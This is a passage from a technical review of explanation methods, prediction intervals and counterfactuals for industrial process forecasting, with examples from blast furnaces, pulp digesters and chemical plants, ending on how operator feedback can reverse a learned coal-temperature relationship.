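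ShaTS, the method that Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested on water-treatment attacks, can group readings by time as well as by sensor. Each second of the ten-second window becomes one player containing all the sensors. The test data captured the start or end of nine attacks. As an attack began, the latest seconds had the highest scores, and as it ended, the influence moved to the earliest ones. In the last window flagged after one attack, only the first second contributed significantly, which correctly showed that the attack was over. Adding up ordinary SHAP scores afterwards showed these patterns less clearly, though the team made this comparison by looking at the plots.

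These time scores and the sensor scores, computed separately, do not show which sensor mattered at which time. An engineer who runs both might find that the coal rate ranks first among the sensors and "two hours ago" first among the times, but she still couldn't conclude that the coal rate two hours ago was decisive. The coal rate may have mattered throughout the window, and something else may have happened two hours ago. She can link sensors to times only if each player is a block of one sensor, or one group of sensors, over one period.

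### A separate explanation for each horizon

POSCO's network forecasts five temperatures, and each can have its own explanation. Explaining all five adds little computation to a Shapley calculation, because each run of the network returns all five values. Comparing the explanations also helps check whether the model uses the delay between a change in an input and its effect. If coal acts after two hours, its influence should lie 110 minutes back for the forecast 10 minutes ahead, 90 minutes back for 30 minutes ahead and 70 minutes back for 50 minutes ahead. This makes a real delay appear as a diagonal band on a chart of past time against horizon. If the influence stays at the latest reading for every horizon, the model is probably not using the delay. One-hour blocks are too coarse for this check, so the coal rate would need shorter ones.

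SHAPformer, a transformer by Hertel and colleagues that can work with missing inputs, explains each of 168 hourly forecasts separately. During training, the software hides each group of inputs at random half of the time. It hides a group by setting the attention weights on that group to zero, so it needs no replacement readings. To explain a forecast, it runs the model on every possible combination of groups and calculates each group's exact Shapley value.

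In tests on a German grid operator's electricity demand, each of the previous seven days of demand was a group, as was each of six other series, such as temperature and holidays. These 13 groups form 8,192 combinations. The forecasts were almost as accurate as those of a standard transformer, with an error of 265.9 megawatts compared with 263.1, but training took 13 times as long. For a forecast starting on 1 December 2019, temperature raised the predicted demand in the cold first days and lowered it in the milder last two, which a single temperature score for the week would not have shown.

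The journal version by Hertel and colleagues (May 2026) adds electricity prices and measures the errors on artificial data with known answers. In the table, the first three SHAP methods explain the standard transformer, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer provides its own weights.

| Method | Time per explanation (demand data) | Error in importance, percentage points (artificial data) | Variation between training runs, percentage points (demand data) |
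|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 137 s | 11.1 | 0.5 |
| Permutation SHAP | 484 s | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| WindowSHAP variant | 3.5 s | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 s | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.03 s | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The known answers favour SHAPformer to some extent because Hertel and colleagues calculated them by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, accounting for the links between inputs. They accept that other explanations could be valid under different assumptions. SHAPformer learns to forecast from either of two related inputs and divides the credit between them, so with duplicate thermometers it would tend to credit both.

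The method would also need changes for a blast furnace. It divides only the past demand by time and treats every other series as one block, so it would not show when the coal rate mattered. Even with one group for each of POSCO's 27 series, running every combination would take almost three hours at the speed of the demand test. Hertel and colleagues suggest evaluating only some of the combinations in such cases. A plant would also have to train a new model, since the method can only explain models trained to work with missing inputs.

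NVExplain, which Li and colleagues at Nvidia published in August 2026, works on an existing model if the software can read its internal representation, the list of numbers into which the model converts its input window. The software moves the window forward one step at a time and measures how far the representation moves at each step, a distance called m. For past step j and horizon h, the score is

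S(j,h) = Σ m(t−1−a) · exp(−a/s(h))

where the sum runs from a = 0 to j − 1 and a counts steps back from the present. The constant s(h) is larger for longer horizons, so older changes count for more. A final calculation turns the scores for each horizon into shares that add up to 1.

Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, with forecasts up to 72 steps ahead. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed the replacement test.

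| Ranking of past steps | Electrical transformer | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Attention | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

NVExplain took 2 to 15 seconds, compared with 20 to 159 for TimeSHAP and 52 to 258 for integrated gradients. An optional second stage, which fits simple linear models as LIME does, lowered the pass rate on all four datasets.

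The formula casts doubt on what these pass rates mean. The distances are never negative, so the sum cannot decrease as j increases, and the method would rank the past steps in the same order for every forecast. The published weather map concentrates on recent steps, which suggests that the order is most recent first. The comparison does not include ranking by recency alone, so it is unclear how much the internal representation contributes. The horizons differ only through s(h), which the user sets in advance. The map would therefore change smoothly from one horizon to the next even if the model relied on the same readings for all of them, and it could not show the diagonal band of a real delay. NVExplain also scores only time steps, not individual sensors. Li and colleagues plan to add sensor scores and to test the explanations with users.

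## How confident: the forecast, the model and the explanation

A display that gives a kappa forecast of 31 with "90% confidence" could mean that the true value will fall within a stated range nine times out of ten, that the model has seen plenty of similar conditions, or that the software would list the same influential sensors if it ran the calculation again. Any of these can be true without the others. A model can give a narrow range in an operating mode absent from its training data, and a sound forecast can come with an explanation that is mostly sampling noise. The EXPLAIN Project advises developers to evaluate the model's performance and the accuracy of its explanations separately, and adds that operators, unlike designers, often don't distinguish between the two. An operator may then reject a good forecast because its explanation looks odd.

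### The range of likely outcomes

A model can learn a range directly by forecasting quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 95% of the time. If q is the forecast of quantile τ and y is the outcome, the penalty during training is

τ · (y − q) when y is above q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) when y is below q

With τ = 0.95, a forecast one degree too low adds 0.95 to the loss, and a forecast one degree too high adds 0.05. Training therefore raises q until only about 5% of outcomes lie above it. The 5% and 95% quantiles bound a 90% prediction interval. The Temporal Fusion Transformer normally produces its ranges this way.

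The interval's width can change with the inputs, which suits a process that is steadier at some times than others. *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling and Optimizing Chemical Processes* (2021) gives an example from a simulated polymer plant. The 90% interval for the melt index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows, was wider in the first 100 hours, when the index was changing more.

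But this training doesn't ensure that a 90% interval will contain 90% of new outcomes. *Plant-wide byproduct gas distribution under uncertainty in iron and steel industry* (2023) reports that coverage, the share of outcomes inside the interval, got worse as the chosen quantile fell from 10% towards 1%. The model had 900 training samples, so only about nine would lie below a 1% quantile.

Split conformal prediction starts from the model's past errors instead, and it works with any forecasting model. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, gives the steps:

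1. Train the model on one part of the historical data.
2. Use it to forecast another part, and record the n absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the one whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user will accept.
4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the range.

Suppose a pulp mill has 19 past errors and wants 90% coverage. Since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, the mill uses the 18th smallest error. If that error is 2.1 kappa units, a forecast of 31 becomes a range of 28.9 to 33.1. The forecast is inside the target zone of 27 to 32, but the range extends above the upper limit.

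The rank is right if the 19 old errors and the unknown error of the new forecast could equally well have occurred in any order, a condition called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to take any place among the 20, from smallest to largest, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old one. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model gets a wide range. With 19 old errors, the range can be at most a 95% range, which uses the largest old error. A 99% range needs at least 99 old errors.

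Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, so each horizon needs its own set of errors. Sabashvili compared methods on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales. The version with separate errors for each horizon met the 90% coverage target and had the best balance between coverage and interval width, while three other methods missed the target. These results may not hold for furnace data, which differ greatly from sales figures.

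For hot metal temperature, the Austrian research centre Pro2Future (2025) reports an error of about 13 °C and a 90% interval that is about 40 °C wide on average. On a furnace with POSCO's 10-degree target band, almost every interval would cross a limit, even if the forecast were in the exact middle of the band, so operators would learn nothing from the crossing. They could still use the interval to see that the iron will stay well above a dangerously low temperature.

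### Weak coverage near the limits

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all forecasts. If the ranges contain 95% of outcomes in normal running but only 50% during upsets, and upsets make up a ninth of the time, overall coverage is still 90%.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) reports uneven coverage of this kind at the chemical company Merck. The data covered about 1,200 batches of a chemical for chipmaking, produced over five years, during which a raw-material supplier moved to another production site. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, predicted a quality measure from raw-material data before each batch. The 90% intervals contained more than 90% of outcomes in the middle of the quality range but less than 90% near the control limits, where a warning matters most. The shortfall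 was larger near the upper limit.

Even so, the intervals were far more useful than the forecasts alone. The forecasts identified only 1.9% of the batches that went outside the control limits. When the team flagged every batch whose interval crossed a limit, they caught over 80%. However, Gao and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, and wide enough intervals would flag every batch. They think coverage was weak most likely because some variables affecting quality were never recorded, which no method of calculating intervals can fix.

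### What drift does to the guarantee

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a statistical version of a stable, in-control process. Plants often depart from this because raw materials change with the season and equipment wears. If the errors used to set the range come from a month that was easier to forecast, the range will be too narrow. Even when a plant runs steadily, successive errors resemble each other, so 19 errors from the last 19 minutes may provide little more information than one.

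The loss of coverage can be large, even with methods designed to adjust for changed conditions. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) tested such methods on air-quality sensors. Intervals moved from spring to autumn, or from one year to another, contained substantially fewer outcomes than they should have.

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the range using its own misses. It replaces the fixed miss rate of 10% with a working rate a, which changes after each outcome:

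a(t+1) = a(t) + γ · (0.1 − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast a is corrected. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% no matter how the data change.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A useless method could meet it by giving an infinitely wide range nine times and an empty one the tenth. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the miss rate too tightly also does harm when the process is stable. In 10,000 forecasts with a true miss rate of 10%, chance alone typically moves the number of misses about 30 away from 1,000. A method that holds the number closer than this has to narrow its ranges when chance has produced too few misses and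 widen them when it has produced too many, even though the process hasn't changed. Gui and colleagues prove that the permitted deviation in the miss rate can shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T forecasts without increasing the order of magnitude of the ranges' error. If it has to shrink faster, the ranges become less accurate.

The correction also has to wait for the outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) compares the forecast horizon with the time over which past errors remain informative. In the paper's simulations, the ratio of the two largely explained how well the ranges worked when the influence of past errors faded steadily, but explained less under other patterns. For the kappa number, laboratory analysis adds to the delay. If a disturbance lasts two hours and the outcome arrives after four, the range will widen only after the disturbance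 is over.

A wider range also can't repair an outdated model. In *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026) simulated abrupt changes in a process and aimed for 90% coverage. With a model that gave old and new data equal weight, coverage fell to 84.4%. Giving recent errors more weight raised it to 89.1%, but made the ranges 72% wider than a much slower reference method's. When the model also gave recent data more weight, coverage was 90.3% and the ranges were only about 1% wider than the reference. The ranking was broadly similar on four real data streams, which included electricity and air pollution but no process plant.

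The Merck results support the same conclusion. Retraining after every five batches brought coverage close to 90%, with intervals about half as wide as the control range. Retraining less often gave lower coverage. Gao and colleagues also suggest tracking coverage over the most recent batches to check the model's health. This check needs many batches, because even a sound model will miss about five of 50 outcomes on average and sometimes eight or more. Each horizon also needs its own check. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) reports tests on Australian electricity prices in which overall coverage was generally close to the target, but coverage over shorter periods varied with the method and the horizon.

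### Conditions the model has not seen

A forecast range calculated from past errors does not widen when the plant enters a new operating mode. An adaptive range does, but only after some actual values have fallen outside it. To warn staff before then, the software has to compare the current inputs with the training data.

One way is to measure their distance from the training average. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the links between sensors into account:

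D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of current readings, μ the list of their averages and Σ the matrix that records how the sensors vary together. Suppose a pump's power and flow have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If power is two standard deviations above and flow two below, D is about 8.9, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

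A distance alone means little to an operator. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* describes a conformal p-value, which shows how unusual the current reading is compared with past ones. If only four of 999 past readings were at least as unusual, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, counting the current reading itself.

Distance from an average is a poor measure of how unusual a reading is when a plant has several modes. As with an average baseline, a state between the modes looks the most normal, even though the plant never runs there. Measuring the distance to the nearest past readings, or keeping one average per mode, avoids this. Sensors that hardly affect the forecast can also raise the distance, so with 648 inputs there are many chances for a false alarm.

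Missed alarms are more serious. At Merck, the supplier's move was easy to see because the raw-material data before and after it formed two separate clusters. A distance check would miss a change in a property that nobody measures, and it can miss a faulty sensor whose readings stay within their normal range. When Zong and colleagues tested an LSTM on steel-ladle preheating, its average error was almost ten times as high with deliberately corrupted inputs as on the real test data. A distance check should easily catch some of the corruptions, such as readings set to zero, but slow drifts may be harder to catch.

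The other common check is to train several networks on the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and see how much they disagree. They should agree where the training data are plentiful and are more likely to diverge where data are scarce.

Engineers can also use the disagreement between models to set the width of the range. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) does this with four models for laboratory corrosion tests. Suppose the forecasts of several kappa models in a pulp mill normally have a standard deviation of 0.5. The software divides each of 19 past errors by the standard deviation at the time, and the 18th smallest ratio is 4.2. In normal conditions, the range is then 31 ± 2.1. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5, the range becomes 31 ± 6.3. The wider range is a sensible warning, but the factor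 of 4.2 comes from familiar conditions, so nobody can promise 90% coverage in unfamiliar ones.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. Networks trained on the same data may all have learned the operators' coal habit, and a false sensor reading reaches every network at once. So although high disagreement is a good reason for caution, low disagreement shows only that training led the models to the same answer.

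### Whether the explanation is stable

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so an engineer can run them several times on the same forecast and compare the scores. Suppose five runs for a blast furnace give the following scores in degrees.

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal rate | −12 | −11 | −13 | −12 | −12 |
| Moisture of the hot air | +3 | −4 | +6 | −1 | +1 |

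The coal score is stable enough to show. The sign of the moisture score changes from run to run, so the display should omit it or mark it as unclear. Taking four times as many samples roughly halves the spread in scores between runs.

Repeated runs reveal only sampling noise. To find out whether the explanation depends on small details of the input, the engineer can add noise to the input about as large as the instruments' error. Neither the forecast nor the scores should change much. She can also compare the scores before and after the model is retrained. But a stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, integrated gradients gives identical scores every time for the same model, input and baseline, even if the baseline comes from the wrong operating mode.

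For LIME, another check is how well its linear model g fits the forecasting model. If R² is 0.4, g misses 60% of the variation in the forecasts, so its coefficients are a poor guide. The engineer should also compare the two models' outputs at the actual input. If the network forecasts 1,480 °C and g gives 1,492 °C, the scores describe a forecast 12 °C higher than the one on the screen. The scores may be wrong even when g fits well.

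The most direct check is to remove the cited input and run the model again. If the explanation attributes 15 degrees of a temperature drop to the coal rate, the engineer replaces the recent coal readings with normal ones, and the forecast should rise by roughly 15 degrees. She then does the same with a few low-scoring inputs, which should make little difference. *TSXplain* uses this kind of removal check.

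If the forecast hardly changes, the explanation is probably wrong. It may still be right if the model responds to the higher of two thermometers, because the forecast then stays the same when only one of them returns to normal. Replacing both readings together shows which is the case. The altered input may also be a combination that the plant cannot reach, so the software should run the distance check on it before anyone relies on the result.

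### Which inputs widen the range

An engineer who sees an unusually wide range may want to know why it is wide. That question makes sense only for ranges that vary with the inputs, such as those from quantile forecasts. Plain split conformal prediction adds the same margin to every forecast at a given time, so the inputs can't explain the width.

*Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023) used SHAP to explain predictions of how long steps in a production process take. It compared the inputs that influence a prediction with those that influence its interval.

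*Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most developed recent work, explains forecasts of product demand at the chemical company Dow, not forecasts of process sensor readings. The forecasting models output a probability distribution, but methods such as LIME and integrated gradients require a single number. The software therefore draws samples from the distribution, calculates the 75%, 90% and 95% quantiles, and explains each quantile as if it were an ordinary forecast.

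An upper quantile can be high because the whole forecast is high or because the range is wide, and its attribution scores mix the two. To isolate each input's effect on the width, an engineer could subtract its score for the 5% quantile from its score for the 95% quantile. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, these differences add up exactly to the change in width from the baseline. If wood chip moisture adds 0.5 kappa units to the 5% quantile and 2.5 to the 95% quantile, it widens the range by 2 units.

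Kamarthi and colleagues describe a case in which Dow lost a major customer for some heating products, and the regular peaks in demand disappeared. With only the older data, the model forecast more peaks and gave a narrow range. With the newer data, it forecast low demand and a wide range, and the explanation gave similar weight to the periods with and without peaks. The researchers conclude that the model was uncertain because its history contained two patterns. Something similar could happen in a digester after a change of wood species, while the input window still contains readings from both species. An operator who saw this could expect the range to narrow as the older readings left the window.

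The measured accuracy is less encouraging. The team inserted artificial patterns into real demand data so that it knew which inputs the explanation should highlight. On its scale, zero means the right input scored no higher than the average for its series, and a value near 1 means it stood out clearly. On the Dow data, the averages for explanations of quantiles ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, even with the team's improvements. Those improvements rely on sales of single products adding up to regional and national totals, and most plant sensors don't form such a hierarchy. Quantiles of a plant's forecasts can be explained too, but the explanations may not be as accurate.

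### From an interval to a decision

The cost rule for stopping production needs the probability that a value will cross a limit, and an interval doesn't give this directly. If misses fall equally on both sides, a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a value above its upper end. An engineer who stops production whenever the upper end crosses the limit is therefore stopping at any probability above 5%. In the earlier example, stopping was worthwhile only above 13.3%, so she would stop too often. The upper end of a 73% interval would fit that threshold, because the chance of a value above it is about 13.3%.

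She can also estimate the probability from past errors if the software keeps their signs. With a kappa forecast of 31 and a limit of 32, she counts how often the true value was more than 1 unit above the forecast. If this happened in five of 19 cases, the estimate is 26%, or 30% if she cautiously counts the new case as another such error, making six in 20. In a pulp mill she would normally be deciding whether to adjust the cooking, but the calculation is the same for a temperature limit at which production must stop. Operators have misread displays of a model's precision, so "about a 3 in 10 chance of exceeding 32" may be safer wording than "90% confidence".

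If the familiarity check raises a warning, past errors no longer support that estimate. It makes more sense to look for a separate measurement, such as an extra laboratory sample, or to slow production until one arrives, than to treat every unfamiliar state as dangerous, which would halt each start-up and each new product grade. If neither is possible and a failure would be very serious, the engineer may have to stop production without a reliable probability.

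An unstable explanation removes a reason for overruling the forecast, but it doesn't change the probability of failure. The engineer with the suspect vibration sensor lowered her estimate from 0.30 to 0.097 because the explanation attributed the forecast to that sensor. That change is justified only if she has confirmed that the sensor ranks first in repeated runs and that the forecast risk falls sharply when normal readings replace the suspect ones. If either check fails, her estimate should be 0.30, and she should stop production unless a technician can test the sensor first.

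## Past cases and what-if changes

An attribution compares a forecast with a baseline, but a baseline such as the plant's average state is hard for an operator to picture. For a more concrete comparison, the software can retrieve a similar episode from the plant's records or compute a counterfactual, which is an input altered to produce a chosen forecast. An operator with a kappa forecast of 34 could look at a day when similar readings led to a kappa number of 30, or at the changes in today's readings that would lower the forecast to 32.

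### Retrieving similar episodes

The software searches the records by treating each past window of readings as a point with one coordinate per reading, so a window at POSCO has 648 coordinates. It scales the readings so that one in hundreds of degrees doesn't outweigh one in tenths of a bar, then finds the past windows closest to the current one. Engineers can use episodes that ended as the model now forecasts to check whether the forecast is plausible, and episodes that began similarly but ended well to see what was different.

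Bhakte and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations*, retrieve both past cases and what-if changes for a simulated chemical reactor. A network classifies the reactor's state as one of two normal states or five faults. In one run, the coolant gradually became too cold. Partway through, the network assigned a probability of 42% to a deactivated catalyst, 34% to the true fault and 24% to normal operation. Stored cases of normal operation then supplied target temperatures of 345.20 degrees for the coolant and 402.10 for the reactor. Operators can adjust the coolant, but the reactor's temperature depends partly on the coolant's, and the stored cases do not show which of the two to change.

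A minute-by-minute comparison can also miss a good match if the same upset took three hours last time and four hours today. Jalali, Rauber and Lampert use dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to line up their shapes before measuring the distance between them. They group past data from simulated engines and show the closest healthy and unhealthy groups beside the current case. In a plant, however, stretching can hide a difference in lag that an engineer would want to see.

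### CoMTE: substituting sensors from a stored case

A retrieved episode may differ from the present in dozens of sensors. CoMTE, from Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, reduces these differences to the few that change the model's output. They developed it for classifiers that diagnose problems in supercomputers. It works as follows:

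1. Among the stored cases that the model correctly assigns to the desired class, such as "healthy", find those closest to the current case.
2. Replace one whole series in the current input with the same series from a stored case, and run the model. Try this for each series separately.
3. Keep the replacement that raises the probability of the desired class the most.
4. Repeat with the remaining series until the probability reaches 95%.
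5. Do the same with the other stored cases and choose the best result, with a penalty for using more than three replacements.

CoMTE's explanation consists of the series it replaces. In one example, Ates and colleagues used it to explain a memory leak diagnosis with two of 839 series, while SHAP returned 187 features. Most of their explanations had fewer than three series, though some had up to ten. When they tested CoMTE on simple models that used only a few known series, its explanations included only series that the model used.

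For a kappa forecast, the search would stop when the forecast enters the target zone instead of when a class changes. Suppose the forecast is 34. Replacing the wood moisture series with one from a better day might lower it to 33, and replacing the liquor strength as well might lower it to 31.5, inside the target zone. The explanation would then consist of those two sensors.

Substituting real series from the past can still produce a physically impossible combination, such as a pump's power from a day in March with today's flow. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) adds that substitution methods can only produce patterns already in the data and may introduce abrupt jumps. CoMTE avoids jumps within a series by replacing all of it, but it does not check that the resulting sensor values are physically compatible.

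### ForecastCF: adjusting the input by gradients

Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, designed ForecastCF for forecasts, and it needs no stored case. The user sets a lower limit a and an upper limit b for each forecast step. For each forecast f that is still outside this band, the software in effect tries to reduce the penalty

(f − a)² + (f − b)²

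The search calculates how the penalty would change with each past reading, moves the readings slightly in the direction that lowers it, and runs the model again. It repeats this until all the forecasts are inside the band or, in the published tests, until it has run 100 rounds. With a kappa forecast of 34 and a band from 27 to 32, the penalty starts at 53 and falls to 25 by the time the forecast reaches 32, where the search stops. The penalty doesn't limit the size of the changes, but they tend to stay small because the search starts from the real readings and stops at the edge of the band.

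Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four types of network on six datasets, including cash withdrawals, share prices and patients' blood pressure. On average, 56% to 100% of the forecast steps fell inside the band, depending on the network and dataset. For comparison, they ran the model on the past case whose actual outcome was closest to the band. This put 22% to 97% of the steps inside the band, fewer than ForecastCF in every combination of network and dataset. But ForecastCF searches directly for inputs whose forecasts fall inside the band, whereas the forecast for a retrieved case can fall outside it just because the model forecasts that case badly.

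ForecastCF handles only one series, the past values of the quantity being forecast. For a blast furnace, it might show that the forecast would be on target if the iron had been eight degrees hotter for the last two hours, which an operator cannot act on.

Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, lets the user choose which other variables may change. The method, CET-X, minimises

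Σ w(t) · (target(t) − forecast(t))² + λ · (size of the changes)

where the weights w(t) set how much each time step matters. A larger λ keeps the changes smaller but leaves the forecast further from the target. The user can exclude the weather, for example, or make changes to an expensive setting cost more. On simulated data from a linear process, CET-X came close to the exact solution.

Kinjo also applied CET-X to Google searches in Japan for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot. To raise the forecast for sake, the method increased searches for hot pot in the most recent months, and Kinjo suggests that making hot pot more available would immediately boost sake sales. Kinjo also notes that searches for sake and hot pot have similar seasonal patterns. If cold weather raises both, promoting hot pot in July may do little to increase sake sales, even though adding hot pot searches raises the forecast.

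More realistic counterfactuals would not remove this problem. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods for multivariate series often produce invalid or implausible results. Their method generates new series with a variational autoencoder, the type of network VAE-LIME uses for its samples. It improved plausibility by 18.7% on radar recordings of gestures and on handwritten letters. A method like this might avoid generating an odd case, such as a summer month with many searches for hot pot. A winter month with many searches for both would look normal, but it would still not show that one causes the other.

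### The prototype at Södra

For Södra's pulp digester, Zhang and colleagues combined CoMTE's search for stored cases with ForecastCF's target band. They chose past cases because operators in their earlier field study already searched the records for similar episodes. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, trained on the digester's historical data earlier in the same project, supplied the kappa forecast and a weight for each sensor.

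One chart on the dashboard shows the current forecast against a green zone from 27 to 32, together with the five nearest historical cases inside that zone. When an operator clicks on a case, a bar chart compares the model's sensor weights for that case with those for the current forecast. In another panel, the operator can plot sensor readings from both periods on one chart. An overview shows all the sensors in order of weight.

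Five operators from one plant tried the prototype on site in February 2024. After exploring it for a few minutes, they answered five factual questions about the charts with help from a facilitator. They then investigated a forecast, described possible causes and said how they would prevent similar problems. Finally, they filled in a survey.

Four of the five rated their understanding of the counterfactuals 6 out of 7, and all five rated their understanding of the weights 6 out of 7. Four chose the combination of counterfactuals and weights as the explanation that helped them understand why the model made its predictions. Three chose the counterfactuals alone for deciding which adjustment to make, and one chose the combination.

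The interview results differed slightly from the survey results, since some operators relied mainly on the historical comparisons. Nearly all used the panel for comparing readings extensively. Some were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings. They wanted more context, such as when the episode happened, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what outside factors had affected the process.

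Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "counterfactuals" were retrieved cases. The software did not look for the smallest change that would bring the forecast into the zone, so operators had to work out which of many differences mattered. Some sensor names were also wrong in both the model and the display. The team discovered this too late to fix it and asked the operators to treat the prototype as a mock-up. The error particularly weakens the part of the study in which operators looked for causes, because an operator who reasons soundly from a wrong sensor name can still reach the wrong cause.

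The survey covered only five people from one plant, so a single different answer would change a result by 20 percentage points. The answers suggest that operators find it natural to base an adjustment on a past case, but nobody checked whether the adjustments they had in mind would have corrected the kappa number.

Copying the settings from similar past episodes could easily fail. Suppose operators use more cooking chemical when the wood is hard to pulp. The nearest episodes with a good kappa number may come from days with easier wood, when operators used less. An operator who copied that lower dose today would leave more lignin in the pulp and push the kappa number further above the target zone.

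### Why a better forecast can mean a colder furnace

The same thing can happen with the fuel in a blast furnace. *An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) describes how operators at JFE Steel in Japan raise the coal rate when they see signs of cooling. In one example, they added coal after two early-warning temperatures had fallen for five hours, and the iron was on target ten hours later. A typical change is 5 kg of coal per tonne of iron.

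The team relabelled decisions that had turned out badly as "no change", then trained a network to predict the decisions from five process variables. Its overall accuracy was 71%, lower than the 77% it would have scored by always predicting no change. But when operators raised the coal rate, it predicted an increase 37% of the time and a cut less than 1% of the time. The coal rate therefore reflects the state of the furnace as well as affecting it.

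In an illustrative example, a disturbance will cool the iron by d degrees, and each extra kilogram of coal per tonne warms it by 2 degrees. If operators add u kilograms, the iron's deviation from its target temperature is

T = 2u − d

Suppose operators see the disturbance coming and always add d/4 kilograms, enough to offset half of it. Then d = 4u, and

T = 2u − 4u = −2u

Coal warms the iron, but in the plant's records each extra kilogram of coal coincides with iron that is 2 degrees colder, because operators add coal when the iron is cold. A model that learns T = −2u, where T is the change in iron temperature and u is the extra coal, forecasts perfectly as long as the operators keep doing this.

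Tonight the disturbance is 20 degrees, and the operators have added 5 kg of extra coal. The model correctly forecasts that the iron will be 10 degrees below target. A counterfactual search for an on-target forecast then recommends removing the extra coal.

| Extra coal per tonne | Model's forecast, relative to target | Actual temperature, relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg (current) | −10 °C | −10 °C |
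| 0 kg (counterfactual) | 0 °C | −20 °C |
| 10 kg (correct action) | −20 °C | 0 °C |

The counterfactual is faithful to the model, because the model would forecast a normal temperature with no extra coal. But anyone who followed the counterfactual would double the temperature shortfall.

Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, give the general result for linear regression. In the notation of the example, it is

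estimated effect = true effect + cov(v, u) / var(u)

where v is everything else that affects the temperature. Here v is −d, or −4u, so the last term is −4 and the estimate is 2 − 4 = −2. In their own numerical example of a feedback loop, the true effect was +1 and regression gave −0.125.

Automatic controllers cause the same reversal. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats a 1991 example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. Increasing the reflux, the condensed product returned to the top of the column, makes the product purer. But the controller and the operators increase reflux whenever purity falls, so the records link high reflux with low purity. Siang and colleagues advise checking in the data historian whether each controller was on automatic or manual when the data were collected.

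More sensors help only up to a point. If the model in the furnace example could also see d, the formulas 2u − d, −2u and −d/2 would fit the records equally well, because coal and the disturbance always move together. Only data from periods when operators changed the coal for some other reason could distinguish them. JFE's operators also react to the colour and particle size of the raw material, which are not in the data. Timing cannot rule out the extra coal as the cause of the cold iron, because the coal comes first.

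The forecast horizon can also be too short to show the effect of a what-if change. POSCO's network forecasts 50 minutes ahead, and a change in the coal rate takes longer than that to affect the temperature, so changing the rate now could not alter any of the five forecast temperatures.

### What is needed before acting on a what-if

A physical model of the process can give a what-if that does not depend on the operators' habits. Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace*, simulate the gas flow, chemical reactions and heat exchange in a JFE furnace. The software predicts the iron's temperature with the current settings, then again with 10 kg more coal per tonne. Dividing the difference by 10 gives S, the effect of one kilogram. If the first prediction for eight hours ahead, when coal's full effect appears, is more than 5 degrees below target,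 the system raises the coal rate by

0.4 · (shortfall beyond 5 degrees) / S

For a predicted shortfall of 15 degrees and an S of 2, the result is 0.4 × 10 / 2, or 2 kg. The software recalculates S each time because the response depends on the furnace's condition. In the simulations, the response was slower when the iron was hotter.

In a trial at a working furnace, the root mean square deviation from the target temperature was 1.6 °C smaller than under manual operation. This is stronger evidence than any test of whether a counterfactual changes a forecast, because it measures the temperature of the iron itself. Hashimoto and colleagues report that physical models can make large prediction errors when the properties of the ore vary, and JFE's earlier system sometimes recommended wrong actions. They added the network that imitates operators to help in these cases.

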